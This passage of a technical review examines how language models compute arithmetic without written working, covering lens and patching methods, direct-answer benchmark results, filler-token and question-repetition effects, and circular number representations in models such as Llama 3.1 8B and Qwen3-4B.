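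Nanda and two junior researchers also built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, but not on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda suggests that they may have made a mistake or that the model may be less capable than Claude. Another possible reason is that Qwen splits numbers into single-digit tokens, which would hide any intermediate value of two digits or more. This outside replication therefore doesn't confirm the arithmetic result, but it also doesn't show that Qwen lacks intermediate values.

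A test on GPT-2 small and medium, OpenAI models from 2019 with 124 and 355 million parameters, gave clearer evidence against the J-lens. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at every layer of the small model and at all but one layer of the medium one. This is partly because the test measured next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at this, and regard it as a strength, since a lens that anticipates the output can hide the steps before it. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. These reasons don't fully explain the result, because the J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it should be good at predicting.

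Model size may be part of the explanation. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better. At layer 19 of the 7-billion version, the J-lens matched 11 percent of the time and the logit lens 3 percent. But size can't be the full explanation, because *The Jacobian lens* reports that the J-lens did better in all six comparisons in a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Those comparisons tested how well concepts could be read from the model, not whether the model used them. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how well their findings apply to smaller models.

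The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to assume that a lens works on a new model. It matters less for whether Claude forms 21, because researchers can check that without a lens.

### Patching and swaps

Patching tests whether the answer depends on an internal state by changing that state during a forward pass. In the simplest version, the experimenter runs a second expression, (4 + 18) × 2 + 7, and saves its state at some layer and position. The experimenter then runs the original expression, replacing the corresponding state with the saved one. If the answer changes from 49 to 51, the saved state carried information that affects the answer.

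However, the patch may have carried something other than the 22. A state from an early layer may carry the number 18, and a state from a late layer may carry the finished answer. A better choice for the second expression is (4 + 18) × 3 + 5, which equals 71. If the patch carries only the bracket's value, the model should now answer the original expression with 22 × 2 + 7 = 51, which is not the correct answer to either expression. If it answers 71, the patch has also carried the finished result or the other numbers.

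Researchers can change less of the state at once by using averages. They take the mean state over many expressions whose brackets equal 22, subtract the mean over many whose brackets equal 21, and add the difference to the state of the original run. The other numbers in the expressions vary at random, so their effects mostly cancel out. This method doesn't use a lens, so it can separately check what a lens seems to show. Researchers can also try each layer in turn to find out when the model uses the value. Changing 21 to 22 should have little effect before the model has formed the value or after it has finished doubling it.

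A coordinate swap makes a similar change using the J-lens, which gives each token a vector in the residual stream. The swap measures how much of the vectors for 21 and 22 the state h contains, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, amounts of 5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 5. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h and the new state is h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ exchanges the two entries of c.

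Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-step factual questions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has changed the answer from 8 to 6. Overall, the swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle step might also change the answer only because the vector for that step contains some of the pattern for the answer. The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the pattern for 6, for example, and the vector for 22 some of the pattern for 51. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the middle step before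 it has the answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so that result doesn't support the same conclusion. Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related inside the model.

Most of what a probe detects may also be irrelevant to the answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe for the middle step and split its direction into a J-lens part, made up of a few J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of the questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when they kept the J-lens part fixed.

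A failed swap is hard to interpret. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tried the same swaps on several kinds of concept. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers in a form that the J-lens misses, or the J-lens vectors for numbers point in slightly wrong directions. Nanda adds that errors in the vectors probably matter more when altering a state than when only reading it.

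A large enough disturbance will change almost any output, so an altered answer isn't enough for success either. A swap of the same size between two unrelated tokens is a useful control. The strongest evidence is a specific wrong answer that follows from the arithmetic. If a 30 replaces the 21, the model should answer 67, and if a 30 replaces the 42, it should answer 37. A pattern that only pushed the model towards one output would not produce both answers.

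### What each test predicts for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

| Test | Stored answer | Rough rules | Step-by-step calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49 | 49, or a near miss such as 39 | 49 |
| Same form, random numbers | Almost always wrong | Often close, sometimes right | Often right, less so on harder problems |
| Probe for 21 | May succeed by adding 4 and 17 | May succeed by adding 4 and 17 | Succeeds, and does better than a probe for 17 + 7 |
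| Lens at the equals sign | 49, without 21 or 42 | Numbers near 49 or ending in 9 | 21, then 42, then 49 |
| Change 21 to 22 inside the model | 49 | 49 | 51 |

Real models can combine the processes in these columns. If a model recalls 49 and calculates it at the same time, changing 21 to 22 may raise the score of 51 without making it the top answer, so researchers need to look at the scores as well as the answer. The last column also assumes that the model adds 4 and 17 first. A model that multiplies out the brackets would form 8 and 34 instead, and a search for 21 would miss its calculation.

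### The standard of evidence

Three findings together make a strong case that a model calculates an intermediate value. First, the value can be decoded from the model's states, either by a lens or by a probe that passes its controls. Second, it appears at the right depth, after the numbers it depends on and before the results that depend on it. Third, when researchers alter the value, the answer changes to the arithmetically correct result for the altered value. *J-Space* proposes a similar list, but with use across different contexts instead of the right depth. Checking this for arithmetic means repeating the test with other numbers and other forms of expression.

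The third part should count most, because intermediate values can be readable and appear in the right order even when the model doesn't use them to produce the answer. Success in this part on random expressions is hard to explain by recall. Failure is weaker evidence, since the researchers may have altered the wrong direction or missed a second route to the answer.

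## How often are models right when they must answer at once?

When they had to answer at once, the strongest models of late 2025 were right about half the time on random arithmetic expressions with six to eight numbers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured this on 3,000 computer-generated expressions using whole numbers from −99 to 99. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number.

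The innermost product is −805, which becomes −27 after the division. Multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting −1,901 from 133 gives 2,034. Worked out this way, five of the six operations must be done in sequence, and one mistake makes the result wrong. For example, rounding the quotient to −26 instead of −27 leads to 1,966.

Recalling whole expressions can't explain much of the score, because there are more than 60 trillion ways to choose six numbers from this range, even before counting different operations and brackets.

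Each prompt contained ten solved examples with only their final answers, followed by an instruction to reply with just the number. Greenblatt prefilled the reply with "Answer:" for Anthropic's models. The other models didn't allow prefilling, so for them "Answer:" went at the end of the question. The second set of problems was 907 easy competition questions, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and from Hungarian high-school contests. These are some of the direct-answer scores, in percent:

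| Model | Random expressions | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |

The scores on expressions appear to come from a subset of 600 of the 3,000 expressions, so their margin of error is up to 4 points either way. On all 3,000, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2 percent. If every expression had six operations and errors were independent, Opus 4.5 would have to get each operation right about 88 percent of the time to reach that score, and GPT-4 would need about 69 percent to reach its score.

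A few points of every score probably come from expressions that are easier than they look. Dividing a positive number by a larger one and rounding down gives 0 whatever the numbers are, so a model can sometimes skip calculating a whole bracket. This may be how GPT-3.5 gets one expression in fifteen right, but it can hardly explain a score near 50 percent.

Newer models weren't always more accurate when they had to answer at once. GPT-5.1 did no better on the expressions than GPT-4o (15.0 percent) or GPT-4.1 (15.8 percent), although OpenAI's models had become much better at problems where they could reason first.

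Memorisation is harder to rule out for the competition problems, because they are published. Greenblatt first tried well-known collections, including past papers from the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80 to 90 percent of those problems at once and did about as well on hard ones as on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of the answers. On the 907 problems in the final set, its accuracy falls smoothly as difficulty rises. Some of these problems need more than arithmetic. When the prompt stated the question five times, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it failed to count the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11 (8).

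### Later models and four-digit multiplication

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, some of them newer. They used 1,000 problems for each of three tasks: evaluating nested expressions like Greenblatt's, multiplying two four-digit numbers, and counting the variables in a short code snippet. Most of the models got nearly every counting problem right, so the other two tasks are more useful for comparing them. On the expressions, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 23.2 percent, both close to Greenblatt's figures. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.0 percent.

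GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 percent on the expressions and 98.5 percent on multiplication, where GPT-5.2 scored 33.2 percent. This could be a large improvement in direct calculation. But the experimenters could not prefill GPT-5.5's reply. They switched reasoning off through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies running the models, and discarded any reply with visible working. Discarding replies can inflate a score, because models tend to write out working for harder problems. The reported margin of error is about what 1,000 retained answers would give, though, so discarding probably doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.5 may instead have done some reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI could see, and the score alone isn't enough to rule that out.

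Discarding replies that contain written working is a serious problem for the Claude Opus 4.6 results. The model scored 61.7 percent on the expressions, and 91.7 percent when the prompt asked it to count from 1 to 100 before answering. With that prompt, it wrote out reasoning in about 90 percent of its replies. Judging by the margin of error, only about 80 of the 1,000 answers remained after Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, and the remaining answers were probably for the easier problems. They could compare discarding with prefilling on Opus 4.5, which scored 67 percent when they discarded replies with working and 57 percent when they prefilled the reply.

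A model's accuracy on multiplication is a poor predictor of its accuracy on nested expressions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 92.0 percent on multiplication and 23.4 percent on expressions, while Opus 4.5 was worse at multiplication (71.8 percent) but much better at expressions. The most extreme case is Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, which scored 90.6 percent on multiplication and 0.9 percent on expressions when the researchers ran it on their own machines. Through OpenRouter, it scored 99.3 percent on multiplication and 18.9 percent on expressions.

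The score of 0.9 percent is lower than GPT-3.5's on similar expressions, so a problem with the local set-up probably caused it, and 18.9 percent is the better estimate. The gap is still very large. A model that got each operation right 99 percent of the time would get about 94 percent of six-step expressions right. Multiplying 4,382 by 7,156 involves sixteen independent products of single digits, which a model can compute in parallel, while most operations in a nested expression must be done in order. This difference may account for much of the gap, although the expressions also include negative numbers, rounded division and remainders, which are probably less common in training text than plain multiplication.

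Neither task completely limits the model to one forward pass, since an eight-digit product takes several tokens. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, avoided this by having models answer through their choice of language. In one test, the prompt gave a sum with a wrong total, along with an unrelated task. The model had to do the task in English if the total was right and in another language if it was wrong. GPT-4.5 chose correctly 95.4 percent of the time on average, and its accuracy fell by only 5.9 points as the numbers grew. But the totals were always wrong by about 20 percent, so a rough estimate was enough, and a model that always used the other language would have scored 100 percent. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model that scored 85.8 percent, used a shortcut. Success on this kind of test is therefore much weaker evidence of exact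 calculation than a correct 2,034.

### Repeated questions and filler

Repeating the question or adding filler tokens before the answer gives a model more forward passes without any written working. Experiments on models released before 2024 mostly found no benefit from filler. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain it had written for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it fell slightly on some. But only one set consisted of algebra problems, and on most of the others even a real chain of thought added less than 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit specific to arithmetic.

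Pfau and colleagues showed a year later that a small transformer could learn to use dots if its training data included suitable written solutions. Their second task illustrates why repeating a question might help. The model had to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but the list was in a simple code whose key came at the end, so the model could not decode anything on a first reading. When the input repeated the coded list after the key, with dots in between, accuracy was 93.6 percent, compared with 78.7 percent without the repetition and 95.1 percent with written steps.

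Ordinary questions have a milder version of the same problem. When a model processes the 4 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it can't use anything that comes after it. If the prompt repeats the expression, the model can use the whole first copy, including the multiplication, when it processes the second 4.

Early evidence on whether repeating the question helps was mixed. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated reading comprehension questions three or five times for five models and found no significant gain. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports gains for every model and benchmark it covers when reasoning is off. On a task called NameIndex, repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. These experiments didn't force the models to answer at once, so some of the gain may have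 come through written steps.

Greenblatt required models to answer directly and found that many recent models benefit from both methods. The scores below are percentages for the random expressions. In the filler condition, the prompt contained a count from 1 to 100 after the question.

| Model | Stated once | Stated ten times | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
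| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |

On the full set of expressions, Opus 4.5 answered 46.2 percent correctly when given the question once and 55.1 percent when given it twice. Accuracy was 59.9 percent with five copies and 60.4 percent with ten, and forty copies were no better than five. By the earlier calculation for six operations, a rise from 46 to 60 percent means that the error rate per operation falls from about 12 percent to 8 percent.

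Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to improve measurably when the question was repeated. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2 to 21.9 percent when the prompt stated each one five times. Greenblatt thinks that models begin to benefit fairly abruptly at a certain level of ability. After that, repetition lets them handle problems that would take a person about 1.3 times as long as those they can handle without it. With five copies of the question, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that should take a typical AIME qualifier three to four minutes, though the time estimates come from Opus 4.5 itself.

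Gemini 3 Pro's drop with filler is hard to explain. An even longer count, from 1 to 300, raised the same model's score on the competition problems from 46.1 to 53.3 percent, which suggests that interference between the filler numbers and those in an expression may not be the cause. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points from counting when Baherwani and colleagues gave it nested expressions. They placed the filler in the model's reply, whereas Greenblatt placed it in the question, and the placement may matter for some models.

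Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, the digits of pi, animal names, colors and the word "pause" repeated. The gains reached 13 points, excluding an unreliable result for Opus 4.6. Nearly every kind helped Opus 4.5, and counting helped it most, by 11.2 points on the expressions and 10.0 on multiplication. Counting helped several open models with multiplication but not with the expressions. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, rose from 70.6 to 77.9 percent on multiplication but fell from 34.5 to 32.7 percent on the expressions.

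One reason may be that filler helps only with problems a model can almost solve without it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on shorter calculations, and filler raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. Their problems define one variable in terms of another, as in ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must then find a value such as 3da − 79, here 164. On Greenblatt's expressions, filler raised the same model's accuracy by only about one point, which is within the margin of error.

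Some of the clearest gains from filler are now in multi-step arithmetic, although Pfau and colleagues thought that adding whole numbers would be too simple for filler to help large models. Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything else, because better arithmetic could also explain the gains on word problems.

### Does filler give a model room to calculate?

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's accuracy, so these gains may have causes other than the obvious one, that the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem. A long row of filler might signal that the problem is difficult or make the model more likely to keep to the required format. It also moves the answer further from the question, which changes how the model distributes its attention.

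In the prompt, Greenblatt told the model that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem", and that sentence could itself have affected the score. After a reader of the post raised this objection, Greenblatt tested it with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. The model scored 45.2 percent without filler and 51.1 percent with filler and the usual prompt. With filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4 percent, and with the filler described as distractor tokens, 51.1 percent. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, it scored 45.8 percent. The gain therefore depends on the filler being present and hardly at all on how the prompt describes it.

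Changing the filler's position is an even better test of whether it works mainly as a signal of difficulty. Filler before the question adds the same text, but the model can't use those positions to process a question that comes later. Baherwani and colleagues compared the two positions in Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, the model scored 71.8 percent without filler, 73.4 percent with filler before the question and 80.7 percent with filler after it. On the expressions, it scored 45.8, 44.2 and 52.5 percent, respectively. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain on their tasks when the filler came first. If filler worked mainly by signaling difficulty, it should have helped in either position.

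An experiment on Qwen3-235B suggests the opposite. The model's weights are public, so Baherwani and colleagues could block attention between chosen parts of the text. They gave it multiplication problems without any solved examples, and counting raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 percent. The geometric mean of the probability of the correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.9 with or without the block. In this case the model can't have used the filler positions to work on the problem, because no information about it reached them.

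The same thing happened when the prompt contained ten solved examples and the filler was random numbers. Accuracy rose from 63.9 to 67.0 percent with filler, and was 67.5 percent when the filler had no access to the final question.

This result is good evidence that extra calculation isn't the only cause of filler gains, but it may not hold for every model. The gains are only about 3 or 4 points, and Qwen3-235B is unusually sensitive to the form of the prompt. The kinds of filler that helped it most without solved examples tended to hurt it with ten examples, and vice versa. With about 100 filler tokens, 16 of the 17 kinds helped when the prompt had two examples, but only nine did when it had twenty. The model also does much worse on the same task without examples (57.3 percent instead of 70.3). Some of its mistakes there may come from the unfamiliar format, and filler might correct those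 without any extra calculation.

Such side effects can be large. Lists of animals, fruits or colors cut Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication from 90.6 percent to almost zero, because the model produced long, rambling text instead of short answers. The drop does not measure its ability to multiply, so a difference between two kinds of filler may have nothing to do with calculation.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked at where in Qwen3-235B the difference between two kinds of filler arises. On the variable-counting task, animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. The researchers patched internal states from the animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Patching at any tested layer up to layer 30, out of 94, recovered over 90 percent of the difference in accuracy, while patching at layer 70 or later made accuracy slightly worse. So the advantage of animal names begins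 early in the network, perhaps because they put the later layers into a more favourable state and not because they hold partial results.

Extra calculation is the best explanation for Opus 4.5's gain from filler, because filler helps only when it comes after the question and helps whatever the prompt calls it. The decisive test has not been done, because it requires blocking attention inside the model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do. The evidence for DeepSeek V3 is more direct. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored states at the filler positions with states from another problem, the model's scores shifted towards the other problem's answer. Much of Qwen3-235B's gain seems to have some other cause.

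Filler adds no depth, but the extra positions could still help with nested expressions. The model might work out separate brackets at different positions, or repeat the same operation to reduce mistakes. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may use filler to process several candidate answers at once, though they have no direct evidence. Their attempts to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better mostly failed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler but no lasting benefit from them.

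### How much written steps add

Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of the competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 90.6 percent when Greenblatt let it reason for up to 12,000 tokens first. Adding filler or repeating the problem raised the direct score to about 51 percent, which closes about an eighth of the gap. Some of the 9.4 percent it missed even with reasoning may be faulty problems, because Greenblatt had a model copy the problems from PDF files and estimates that more than 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong.

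The gap was already large in older models. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with written steps for 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains from written steps were 66.9 points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 41.6 points on MATH (competition problems). Written steps made little difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension.

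The contrast also appears within MMLU, a collection of exam questions on dozens of subjects, from history to physics. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95 percent of the total gain from written steps on this test came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

A model that answers directly can fail because it chooses the wrong operations or because it performs them badly. To separate these causes, Sprague and colleagues had models first turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a set of equations, and then find the answer from the plan. Models that wrote out the steps did better than models that answered directly from the plan, and an ordinary computer program given the plan did better still. Much of the benefit of written steps therefore comes from performing the operations more accurately.

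## How does a model add or multiply two numbers internally?

Longer calculations consist of operations on two numbers at a time, and researchers understand addition best. Most of the evidence comes from open models with four to eight billion parameters, because anyone can examine and alter their internal states. These models are much weaker than the ones with the best direct-answer scores.

A model receives the number 17 as an entry in its vocabulary, and that entry doesn't indicate that 17 lies between 16 and 18. So during training, the model has to learn a vector for 17 that it can calculate with.

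### Digits and circles

Models represent numbers on something like a line, with larger numbers further along it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from a model's states. For Mistral 7B, the median error was about 2.3 percent on synthetic prompts and 19 percent on scientific papers. These estimates are accurate enough to tell 50 from 500 but not to add exactly. When two numbers differed by less than about 15 percent, comparing the probe's estimates was no better than guessing which was larger.

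Llama 3 8B's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add by moving along a number line. That method would mostly produce near misses, such as 831 or 834 when the sum is 833. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found that the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

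They then looked for the digits inside the model with probes that place each digit on a circle, with 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart so that 9 is next to 0. With one probe per digit, they recovered 91 percent of unseen numbers exactly. They recovered 7 percent with the same method in base 9, and less than 1 percent with a single circle for the whole number. The result was almost the same for Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time.

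To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it modulo 10. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model answer "375 + 0 =" with 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close in about half the cases. A random replacement would be expected to give the exact number just 0.1 percent of the time, so the circles do affect the answer, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways.

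In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that three models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) represent the whole number, rather than its separate digits, on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point on it, while the circle of period 100 goes round once between 0 and 99. Each number has nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark rebuilt GPT-J's state for the first number from these coordinates and patched it into the model, it had 86 percent of the real state's effect on the score of the right answer. A version rebuilt from the nine directions in which the states vary most had 73 percent.

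The two descriptions overlap. On the circle of period 100, the numbers from 10 to 19 lie between 36 and 69 degrees, and those from 20 to 29 lie between 72 and 105 degrees. A probe for the tens digit could therefore succeed by reading this circle, even if the model doesn't store the tens digit separately.

### Adding 8 and 6 on a set of circles

Each number is an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns. The results for 8 + 6 on four of the circles are below.

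| Period | Angle of 8 | Angle of 6 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 100 | 28.8° | 21.6° | 50.4° | 14, 114, 214, … |

With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is 144 after subtracting a full turn, the position of 4. This gives the last digit but doesn't distinguish 14 from 24. With period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 50.4 degrees, the position of 14.

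The model isn't precise enough to get the exact answer from the large circle alone, where an error of 4 degrees would turn 14 into 15. The large circle therefore gives the approximate size, and the small ones select the exact number. For example, 14 and 15 are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The model doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the 1 in 14 comes from the large circle.

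However, the model's states contain coordinates, not angles, and adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. One way to add the angles is to use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which would require the model to multiply values that depend on the two numbers. For 8 and 6 on the circle of period 10, this gives 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × (−0.59), or about −0.81, which is the cosine of 144 degrees. Another method is to add the two points, which gives the direction halfway between them, at 252 degrees, and then double that angle to get 504 degrees again. Researchers have found both methods in small transformers trained on modular addition, and call the first Clock and the second Pizza.

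Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three of their models use Clock. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the circles of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the circles of the sum, and later blocks turn them into scores for the answer tokens. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. Their evidence shows the circles before and after this step, and they only suspect that the identity connects them. They also found that the circles of the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

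### Six months after August

Later work studied Llama 3.1 8B more fully, starting from a question about months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also arrange days of the week and months in circles. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by going halfway round a circle of twelve.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. It does the addition in layer 18, but a circular representation of the answer month doesn't become readable at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

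Feucht and colleagues found the layer by learning the few directions in the residual stream that carry the month, the number to be added and the result, and patching only those directions. When they replaced the month or the number with one from another question just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, the answer changed accordingly more than 95 percent of the time. Just after the block, replacing the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the result worked almost every time. They found the same pattern for weekdays and hours, and a less sharp version of it for ordinary sums.

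The best evidence that ordinary addition and calendar and clock questions share one mechanism comes from patching between them. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. Such patches worked about as often as the model answers these questions correctly without a patch, and at least 40 percent of the time for all three kinds of calendar and clock question. They also copied the result for six months after August into an ordinary addition problem, and the model answered 14. Patches in this direction never made it answer with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the patch, so the model had not yet converted them to months.

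Some of these patches produced 114 instead of 14. If such answers are counted as correct, over 60 percent of the patches gave the expected sum. The extra hundred makes sense if the model represents the sum on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

Llama 3.1 8B often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. For month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the right sum (here, 10 + 20 = 30) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the error must have come from converting the sum to a month (30 to June). Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion. It probably doesn't use a general procedure for remainders, because it can't reliably do arithmetic modulo 12 when prompted to explicitly.

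Much of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in its feed-forward block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86 percent. The other layers kept working in both tests, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing just the two that track odd and even made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number, as the role of the small circles would predict.

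These neurons may also perform the missing multiplication. In Llama, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the month, day or hour, and the other on the number to be added. The trigonometric identity requires this kind of product. For ordinary sums, the two inputs are less clearly separated, because both values depend on both numbers.

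Feucht and colleagues also changed the circles directly, using probes trained only on ordinary sums. If the model is asked which month is four months after March, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should make it answer June instead of July. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching results are stronger evidence because they use states that the model itself produced, but they cover only one model and only questions that count forwards.

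### Where carrying goes wrong

When a sum is too long for one token, the model has to write the leftmost digits first, so it must account for any carries from digits it hasn't written yet.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, which has a separate token for each digit, adds numbers. They gave it 10,000 problems adding three ten-digit numbers, so the carry into a column could be 0, 1 or 2. They then trained probes on the last layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit. The probes identified the last digit of that column's sum before the carry was added with 98.6 percent accuracy, and the incoming carry with 96.8 percent. They identified the digit the model was about to write with 98.8 percent accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9 percent.

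Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates how much all the columns to the right contribute, a quantity they call the carry potential, rather than storing the carry as a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

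If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number. For example, 2333 + 2333 + 2333 = 6999, and 2333 + 2333 + 2334 = 7000. In the first sum, the lower columns contribute 0.999 to the thousands column, so there is no carry. In the second, they contribute exactly 1, so there is a carry. A small error in the estimate would make the first digit 7 instead of 6 in the first sum, or 6 instead of 7 in the second.

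Qwen3-4B's errors follow this pattern. Off-by-one mistakes are common when the potential is near 1 or 2 and rare near 1.5. The best-fitting noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would miss the carry almost half the time at a potential of 1.002 and about one time in six at 1.05. At 1.5 it would almost never go wrong.

The carry is a weaker part of the calculation than the column sum. When Wen and colleagues calculated each digit from their probes' readings of the column sum and the carry, 86.7 percent of the digits were right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while replacing the column sum reading with the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

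They also pushed the model's state from a typical case with a carry of 1 towards one with a carry of 2, and the digit changed from 4 to 5. Cases near the threshold needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence than the error pattern because the two typical cases also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so the push could change the digit even if the model had no separate representation of the carry.

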